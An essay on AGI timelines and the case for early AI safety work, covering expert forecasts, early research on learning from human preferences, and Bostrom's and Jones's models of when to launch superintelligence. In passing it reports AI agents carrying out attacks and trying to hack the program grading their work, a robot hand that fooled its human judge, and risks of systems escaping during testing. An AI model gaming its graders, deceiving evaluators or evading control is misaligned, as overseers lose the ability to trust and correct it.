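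At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new program had raised the best Winograd score from 50 or 60% to about 70%. The Winograd prediction had not yet been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote, but the researcher who made it had less reason to be confident.

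Yudkowsky admitted that he chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and that experts have also said "fifty years" about things that did take fifty years or more. His examples show that an expert's sense of how long a technology will take is weak evidence, so waiting is risky, but they don't show that AGI was near in 2017. Ng and Brooks said AGI was centuries away. A sceptic could instead have answered Yudkowsky by naming a trigger in advance, such as a test for machines, and promising to start safety work once a machine passed it.

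Events have mostly borne him out. Even in September 2026, Jensen Huang and Legg disagreed about whether existing systems were already AGI. But he underestimated how much people would react without an agreed signal. The warnings from Hinton and Bengio in 2023 and the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 led many people who had ignored earlier signs to react, though by Legg's forecast the attacks came less than two years before minimal AGI.

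### What the 2025 survey asked

The argument from distance gained new support in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) included a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. In its most quoted result, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

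News reports changed the question slightly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about scaling up large language models, and TechSpot as one about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording covers every current approach, so the respondents were rejecting more than language models. But the question had no date in it, so someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea and expects it next year would give the same answer as someone who expects to wait until 2300.

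The 76% may also describe a much smaller and more self-selected group than the 475 respondents, because people could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose robots, and 36% chose public perceptions of AI. "Unlikely" might mean a 5% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another, and either would be high enough to worry about if the result could be a disaster.

The survey is weak evidence for longer timelines, although one of Helen Toner's readers cited it in support of them. In 2025 Hassabis named several breakthroughs that he thought AGI still needed, including the ability to keep learning after training, yet he now expects AGI within two to three years. Russell, who helped to organise the survey, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", but he has also spent years urging people to prepare. Someone can therefore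 doubt that today's methods will be enough and still expect AGI soon or want to start safety work now.

### When "long" timelines became short

Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, noted in 2025 that the meaning of "short" timelines had changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of very advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while skeptics saw no evidence that it would come within 30. Saying that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 was a bold claim, and Toner recalled a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036.

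Toner (2025) reports in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that company leaders and many traditional sceptics were by then giving dates between three and twenty years away, so a position once considered radical had become the cautious one. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If preparation takes twenty years, someone who accepts Erdil's date should have started in 2025.

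Toner's point applies mainly to people who follow AI closely. One reader described a meeting two months earlier at which someone asked a group of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes." They may have known less about AI than Toner's sources did, but they knew more about physics. Still, her argument requires only that enough informed people take an early date seriously to make it unreasonable to rule that date out.

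### Which sceptical claims have events overtaken?

Events in 2026 undermined several of the sceptics' arguments. Ng told Splinter that he saw no path for the software he and his colleagues wrote "to turn evil", and he and Brooks both discussed the danger as though it required a conscious machine. When OpenAI's agents carried out attacks last summer, people could worry about it without first deciding whether the agents were conscious. Ng was right that programs needed far more text than people do, and language models still do, but they became very capable anyway.

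In 2025 sceptics often pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve but on which the best models scored below 5%. One sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to results from the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same sceptic had said that even a perfect score would only show progress towards AGI, not prove that a system was one. By that standard, there has been a great deal of progress towards AGI since 2025.

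He had also said that language models helped mathematicians search the literature but did not produce new ideas. In December 2026, djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Live Science's 2025 suggestion that progress was stagnating has proved just as wrong.

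Other sceptical claims have held up better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. By Legg's standard, he is right about 2026, with a few weeks left in the year. But in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus also doubted that many people would publicly disagree with him, and Legg now does. Whether scaling alone could produce AGI remains unsettled, because companies have changed their training methods as well as their scale. Brooks's date of 2300 can't be refuted yet either. In mid-2026 he dropped the long tables of predictions he had been checking every January since 2018. He explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that few dates were left to check and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

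### Making something safe before knowing what it is

Starting safety work early doesn't help if the work can't be done yet. In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build AGI. "I think we have a bit of a chicken and egg issue here," he replied. He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and certainly not on how a human-level AI would work. He asked how anyone could make such a thing safe without understanding it. He thought people could usefully study some theoretical questions, but expected an abstract analysis of the problem to be "very shaky".

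Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised similar doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before the computer existed. He expected researchers to develop new ways of thinking about intelligence before anyone built AGI that would make the institute's work irrelevant.

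Tallinn compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei, also on the call, thought this assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what people expected, and the steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs can't help the bomb squad by thinking up suggestions before it arrives.

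In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in which he advised against donating to the institute. He argued that an AGI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because any mistake in the theory could be catastrophic. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer possibility he had raised with Tallinn, an AI that works as a tool, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

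These doubts are harder to answer than Ng's, because they apply no matter how close AGI is. But Karnofsky assumed, as he told Tallinn, that to write a program that could design AGIs, people would probably have to "fundamentally understand and formalize what general intelligence consists of". If so, safety researchers could wait for that understanding and then use it.

Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but the training produces billions of numbers whose workings nobody fully understands. Having a powerful system gives researchers something to experiment on, but it can still leave them with much of the ignorance that Legg described in 2011.

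Tallinn also correctly warned in 2011 that a system which only answered questions would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and then did it. Karnofsky replied that no reasonable person would be tempted to let Google Maps drive their car. Companies now sell agents that work much as Tallinn described, with a program that passes a model's decisions to other software and returns the results to the model. Tallinn could foresee the problem without knowing what kind of network these systems would use, because people would have the same reasons to connect a capable system to the world whatever its design.

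### What became of the early work

The record of early safety research is a better test than either side's analogies. Legg and Amodei helped Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind write one of its clearest successes, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train an agent to do something that people can recognise but can't easily define.

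A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The researchers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the person's choices, and train the agent by trial and error to earn high scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write down what a backflip was.

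The method could also fail in a way that mattered later. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person judging it as though it was grasping the object.

In 2022 OpenAI used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed within the year. Legg, who had helped develop the method, criticised it in 2023 as unlikely to be robust.

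In 2017 nobody knew that the most capable systems would be chatbots. Developers now steer a model by telling it to prefer the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person. AAAI's chapter on safety, which Russell co-chaired, says that most AI researchers "would have laughed" at this method five years earlier. That supports Karnofsky, because researchers could not have planned for such a method. But the method also has a model learn from comparisons between answers, with an AI making many of the choices that people made in 2017. The early work was therefore useful in a design that its authors had not foreseen. The chapter also calls today's alignment methods extremely brittle, so the early work helped with the problem but did not solve it.

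A year before the paper on preferences, Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It described how a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded their work, which is the same kind of failure in a far more capable system. Identifying the problem early did not prevent it, but researchers recognized it when it happened.

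MIRI's 2014 research agenda was more abstract. It asked, for example, how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, and how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI's 2016 paper *Logical Induction* answered part of the first question. It describes an algorithm that sets its probabilities like prices in a market, so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by betting against it while risking only a limited amount. The result was elegant, but the algorithm was far too slow to use and has played no visible part in how companies train language models.

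MIRI reported in 2020 that a newer line of research had also fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It later parted ways with the team working on the theory of agents.

Legg's prediction of shaky results looks right, but MIRI's failure has at least two possible explanations. The work may have been too far removed from any real machine, or a handful of people may have needed decades they didn't have. MIRI itself blamed the lack of time. Its researchers also did useful work, more in identifying problems than in solving them. In 2015 they and a colleague introduced the term "corrigibility" for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and safety researchers still use it.

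These cases support early work on existing systems, as long as later systems are likely to have the same problem, but two or three cases can't establish a rule. The preference research also had a possible drawback that the abstract research didn't. It made language models much more pleasant to use, which helped companies sell them and may have brought AGI closer.

### Could the effort do more good elsewhere?

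Someone may think early safety work can succeed but is still a poor use of time. Ng, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), said that talk of evil AI distracted people from the much more serious issue of job losses. Brooks thought climate change and other threats were likely to hurt people sooner. Toner described some people with long timelines who wanted researchers to concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

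False alarms could also damage the field's credibility. If people hear for twenty years that AGI is about to arrive, they may have stopped listening by the time the warning is correct. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report chaired by Brooks, describes how inflated promises have repeatedly led to "AI winters", in which funding dried up. It also describes how social scientists wasted effort studying what would happen to truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, because they relied on wildly optimistic forecasts.

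The usual reply is that a small chance of preventing a very large disaster can be worth more than a certain but smaller benefit. Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives soon enough for the work to matter, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. The programme removes one ten-thousandth of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

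0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

A very good health charity might save a life for about $5,000, so the same $20 million would save 4,000 people. On these numbers the safety programme is twice as good, although there is a 99% chance that the disaster it is meant to prevent would not have happened even without the programme.

But the result depends heavily on the ten-thousandth, which nobody can measure. If the programme removes only one part in a hundred thousand, it saves 800 lives and the charity is five times better. The figure should also count only the benefit of doing the work now rather than later. If researchers ten years from now could do the same work in a week, most of that benefit disappears. And if Amodei was right in 2011 that people might cause the disaster while trying to prevent it, the figure could be negative, in which case higher stakes make the programme worse.

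Tallinn's answer to Karnofsky avoided most of these details. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and said this gave him the outlook of someone with a terminal illness, for whom doing nothing is much worse than trying something at the wrong time. That is a good reason to look hard for a treatment, but not to take one that doesn't work, and Karnofsky's complaint was that nobody had shown that safety work would help. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, also from 2011, he argued that when an estimate is mostly guesswork, people should trust it less and stay closer to what they would have expected without it. Tallinn's argument is therefore most convincing when there is independent evidence that the work helps, as there was for preference learning by 2022, and least convincing when it relies entirely on the size of the disaster.

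Early safety work also took less away from other problems than Ng and Brooks implied. In 2011 Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups in the world that took AGI safety seriously. Moving all of them to climate change would not have noticeably affected the climate. The first few people in a neglected field can also pick the easiest useful problems, so each probably achieves more than the ten-thousandth person to join a large one. This reply weakens as the field grows, and it never justified moving most AI researchers into safety.

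Some safety work helps with both current systems and future AGI. Learning from human preferences, for example, made chatbots more useful to ordinary people. AAAI's safety chapter calls the division between present and future harms misleading, and about 56% of respondents wanted the researchers who study each kind to coordinate more.

The risk to credibility needs a separate calculation, because it comes mostly from public warnings rather than quiet research. If there is a 10% chance that AGI comes soon, an urgent warning will be premature nine times out of ten. To be worthwhile, it must do at least nine times as much good when it is right as harm when it is wrong. People tolerate some false alarms. Yudkowsky could not remember a fire alarm that had turned out to mean a fire, but he still left the building each time because leaving took only a few minutes. A warning can be wrong often without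 much harm if it asks for a few research grants, but not if it asks governments to halt an industry.

The AI winters are also an imperfect precedent, because they followed exaggerated promises about what AI could do, not warnings about its dangers. They may even have delayed preparation for those dangers. According to AAAI's chapter on safety, AI researchers learned from the winters to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. So researchers' fear of looking foolish again was part of the reason so few experts were studying AGI safety in 2011.

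Ng later became less dismissive. In *Existential risk*, a letter to his readers, he was still unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction, but he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and arranged to speak to people who thought it could.

### How Legg could believe both

In 2011, Legg thought that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and also that abstract work on its safety was shaky. These beliefs are consistent, because expecting AGI soon is not a reason to support any safety work on offer. A short timeline raises the chance that the work will be needed, but not the chance that a particular piece of it will succeed.

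The two beliefs are more alarming together than either is alone. Suppose useful safety work takes eight years and can't start until researchers can see roughly what an AGI will look like, five years before it arrives. Preparation will then be three years late whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2130, because nobody can use the extra decades. The only remedies are to learn something useful before the design is clear, to do the later work faster, or to slow down once the design is in view. This is close to the Halloween scenario.

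The two beliefs also explain Legg's 2009 funding plan and what he did next. At DeepMind he could study real systems as they appeared, and by 2017 he was helping to train them on human preferences. A critic could object that he was solving the chicken-and-egg problem by bringing AGI closer. If people can learn how to make AGI safe only by building something close to it, each group that tries will also shorten the time everyone else has to learn.

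A reader of Legg's 2011 interview thought he had overlooked the possibility that researchers could study a whole class of designs without building any, check which were safe, and build only those. That order would have been better, but nobody has yet managed it for a system as capable as today's language models.

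## What is lost if AGI arrives late?

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI led to medicine that could have saved them, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, and AGI arriving too soon might be the smaller worry. Nick Bostrom has made influential calculations on both sides. In 2003 he argued that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he considered only the interests of people already alive, and came much closer to concluding that speed matters more.

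### People who might never live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, the resources around each star might support 10^42 computer operations a second. A human brain needs at most about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people at once, and the supercluster could support 10^38. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or very roughly 10^29 for each second of delay.

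Readers who doubt that a computer could simulate a person can use his lower figure, which assumes that each star supports only 10^10 biological people. The loss would still exceed ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Delay loses a great deal by these numbers, but extinction would lose far more. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting one year late would lose about a billionth of the total, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it. That reduction would therefore justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put nearly all their effort into reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

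This assumes that a life a billion years from now matters as much as one today. Bostrom thought the conclusion could hold under some discounting of the future, but even a low discount rate makes the justifiable delay much shorter. At a discount rate of r a year, a delay of D years multiplies the value of the whole future by e^(−rD). If extinction is otherwise unlikely, cutting its risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 0.01/r years, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1% and four months at 3%.

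Even without discounting future benefits, waiting is risky because something else could destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as dangers that a safe superintelligence could reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to raise it otherwise.

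Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, turned this trade into a rule. Let S be the chance that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, and h the yearly chance that something else ends humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises S by a proportion greater than h. If h is 0.1% and S is 80%, another year has to add more than 0.08 percentage points to S. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

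### Bostrom's model for people alive now

People who hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view care only about people who exist, not those who might, so they have less reason to be patient. On this view, nothing is lost if space is never settled, but dying of old age a year before a cure is a great loss. Bostrom (2026) works out the view's implications in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

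His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

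(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

But people can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and safety research shrinks it at a rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

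(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The left-hand term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The other is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if this is negative, they should launch at once. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A yearly cut of 10% means that a risk of 20% falls to 18% after a year.

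| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If research barely progresses, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

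Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life after AGI count for less. Expecting life after AGI to be much better shortens it, and risk aversion lengthens it slightly. In one version with all three adjustments, if AGI starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 21% at launch.

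In a more detailed version, he assumes that researchers learn fastest just after they have a system capable of AGI, because they can test it and use it in their work. Risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when such a system first exists, the best pause is about 1.3 years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as he puts it, hurrying towards AGI and then pausing before using it widely.

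Bostrom assumes that 1/40 of people die each year, which makes short delays look much more harmful than they are. At that rate, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion people alive would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. Everyone who survives until a successful launch gains 1,400 years, whatever their age, so the loss from waiting a year depends on how many people die in that year. If his formula uses the actual rate of about 0.73%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to more than 11 years. It would be a few years shorter in practice, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

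### How much risk is wealth worth?

AGI could bring economic growth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it, and asks how long they should keep it running.

The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. Jones uses a standard utility function, in which a person who consumes c has well-being

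u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ is 1. Death scores zero, and ū sets how much better than death life is. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value and the less willing people are to gamble. With logarithmic utility, well-being rises without limit, though ever more slowly. With γ above 1, it can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

Jones shows that people should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. In his example, growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, so the ratio is 10. Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, to raise the ratio from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that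 time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

With γ at 2, the ratio reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, and people with any of these utility functions shouldn't run it at all. Jones says he made up the yearly risks.

He then considers an AI that poses a risk only once, at the start, and works out the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, he assumes consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, growth is either 10% a year or so fast that consumption becomes infinite at once.

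| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan of 200 | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, lifespan of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling the lifespan does far more to justify the risk than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption soon adds little to well-being, but a year of life gained is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. Jones finds the near-logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that people would accept almost any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. For people who share his doubts, the case for building AGI quickly depends mainly on the medical advances it could bring.

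Jones also assumes that growth stops once people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allowed ordinary growth of 2% a year to continue. With almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that made the AI 5 or 10% less dangerous. The pause did more good than harm only when people still valued extra wealth highly, and either they cared a lot about the future or the pause made the AI 10% less dangerous.

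Jones's later work supports spending more on AI safety, even for people who want the benefits soon, since the money could reduce risk without delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each of them. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations.

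### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If AGI would end those deaths, a year's delay would let 0.73% of the people alive now die. For them, the delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

The required reduction in risk is a little smaller if AGI is already very dangerous, because AGI that arrives a year earlier saves nobody if it ends in disaster. At a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, or about 3% of the risk. That seems achievable. At 5%, safety research has to remove 14% of the risk in that year, which is harder, and at 1% it has to remove nearly three-quarters. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about delay just because they disagree about how dangerous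 AGI is.

If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points.

The cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay is also smaller if AGI cures diseases but people still grow old and die. Many of the people it saved would be elderly and might gain ten years each, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If we count years of life instead of lives, the required cut is less than 0.2 percentage points, even if AGI could prevent every death in that year.

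Counting future generations changes the result far more. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years, extinction would mean the loss of around 138 billion lives, and the break-even cut would be about 0.04 points. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, it would be a ten-millionth of a point. With his figures, deaths during the delay hardly affect the answer, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first.

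### Would delay really cost so many lives?

The calculation counts every death that AGI would prevent as a result of the delay, but medicine may prevent some of those deaths even without AGI. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but had never estimated the chance that biotechnology would extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress.

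His paper estimates how much this could matter if a system capable of AGI already exists, has a 50% risk, and becomes safer at the rates in his detailed version. At today's death rates, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate had already fallen to the level he expects AGI to achieve, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 for people who discount the future less.

AGI's benefits may also spread slowly. Doctors have to test new treatments, factories have to make them, and poor countries may wait years for them. Bostrom makes this point about AI just short of AGI, and it would presumably apply to AGI too at first. But a slow rollout does not by itself make delay less harmful. If a cure takes ten years to reach everyone, delaying AGI by a year pushes every stage of the rollout back a year. The delay then causes about as many deaths as it would if the cure reached everyone immediately,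 but the deaths happen later. Slow spread strengthens the case for delay only if people use the extra time to shorten the rollout, or if other treatments arrive in the meantime.

Delay is also worthless unless people use it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Without productive safety research, slowing down exposes people to existing models for longer and doesn't make the next advance less dangerous.

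If safety research is productive, it could greatly reduce the risk. Gan models a rapid advance to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control if the advance goes at full speed. He estimates that a company could halve the risk in about three months by putting all its computing power into safety research. Even if research is somewhat less productive, in his model a policy of learning first and then catching up reduces the risk to 8% while delaying each advance by no more than a year. That cut of 67 percentage points is about ninety times the break-even figure, though losing control of AI need not kill everyone. The weak point is his estimate of how productive safety research is, which he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured that productivity.

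### Can people undo a delay?

A common argument for waiting is that people can end a delay at any time but can't undo extinction. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but not for someone who dies during the delay, because their death is just as permanent. On a strictly person-affecting view, the option to launch later therefore has value only for those who are still alive.

Waiting also lets people learn how dangerous a system is before they launch it. Bostrom models this with safety tests that riskier systems fail more often. In one case, with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause by about two years because good results let people launch sooner. In every case he considers, people do better by using the test results to decide when to launch than by fixing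 a date in advance.

Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. Each time the launch date came around, people might find the immediate risk too frightening and put it off again. Those in charge would also tend not to be very old or very ill, so they would have less to lose by waiting.

### Whose interests count?

The calculations for existing people leave out much of what those people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that many people care about future generations, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

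In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said he was only working out what follows from the person-affecting view, not endorsing it. He thought it could be one part of a more complicated ethical position. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. But governments that neglect the distant future could still object to ending it.

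The life-expectancy calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 people in every hundred. The same arithmetic would justify killing those 97 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, since 3 × 1,400 is slightly more than 100 × 40, but hardly anyone would agree to that. Jones makes the same simplification and acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risks they should accept.

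Some of Bostrom's readers objected that AI could make life worse than death. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's model doesn't include outcomes worse than death, and adding them would make an unsafe launch less attractive.

Others wonder whether people would want to live so long. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life has less to gain from AGI, and Bostrom accepts that this would make the best delay significantly longer. But he thinks people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

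### Other costs of waiting

Advocates of speed also point out that delay hurts some people more than others. A dying person can't wait ten years for a cure the way a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from a good one. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, it should therefore launch sooner than his main results suggest.

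Waiting could also make AGI more dangerous. If companies stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, they could make a sudden leap when they started again, with less chance to learn from weaker systems first. McAleese and Bostrom both cite this risk, known as a hardware overhang. Bostrom adds that a pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or require so much surveillance that the world became more totalitarian. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

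These losses depend on how people delay AGI. A company that uses its lead over rivals to test for a few extra months causes few of them, whereas a worldwide ban could cause many. They are better arguments against badly designed pauses than against AGI arriving later.

### Where Bostrom and Legg agree

Like Bostrom, Legg compares AI to surgery. Neither thinks that people should wait for a perfect guarantee of safety or that the possible benefits make the danger unimportant.

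They also agree that much of the best safety work has to wait for a real design. Bostrom's pause between building AGI and using it widely would give researchers time for the late safety effort in Legg's 2009 funding plan. Both plans rely on the system being safe enough to study. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. If a system can escape or do serious damage while researchers are testing it, the pause begins too late.

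The main difference is that Bostrom calculates how long people should wait, while Legg expected people to put progress ahead of safety. If Legg is right, people may never take the pause that Bostrom recommends.

Legg's 2011 estimate of the risk from badly made AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", is too wide to determine how long to wait before launching AGI. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic model implies launching immediately at an initial risk of 5% and waiting more than nine years at 50%.

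## How should safety researchers divide their effort when the date is uncertain?

Bostrom's calculations are for people who can choose when to launch an AGI, which safety researchers usually can't. They have to choose what to work on without knowing whether AGI is two years away or thirty, and a project that would be excellent if they had thirty years may be worthless if they have two.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of a piece of work depends on when it is done. He thought that research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too early, while work that helped the field grow, or pointed it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much.

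### Why early research can miss its target

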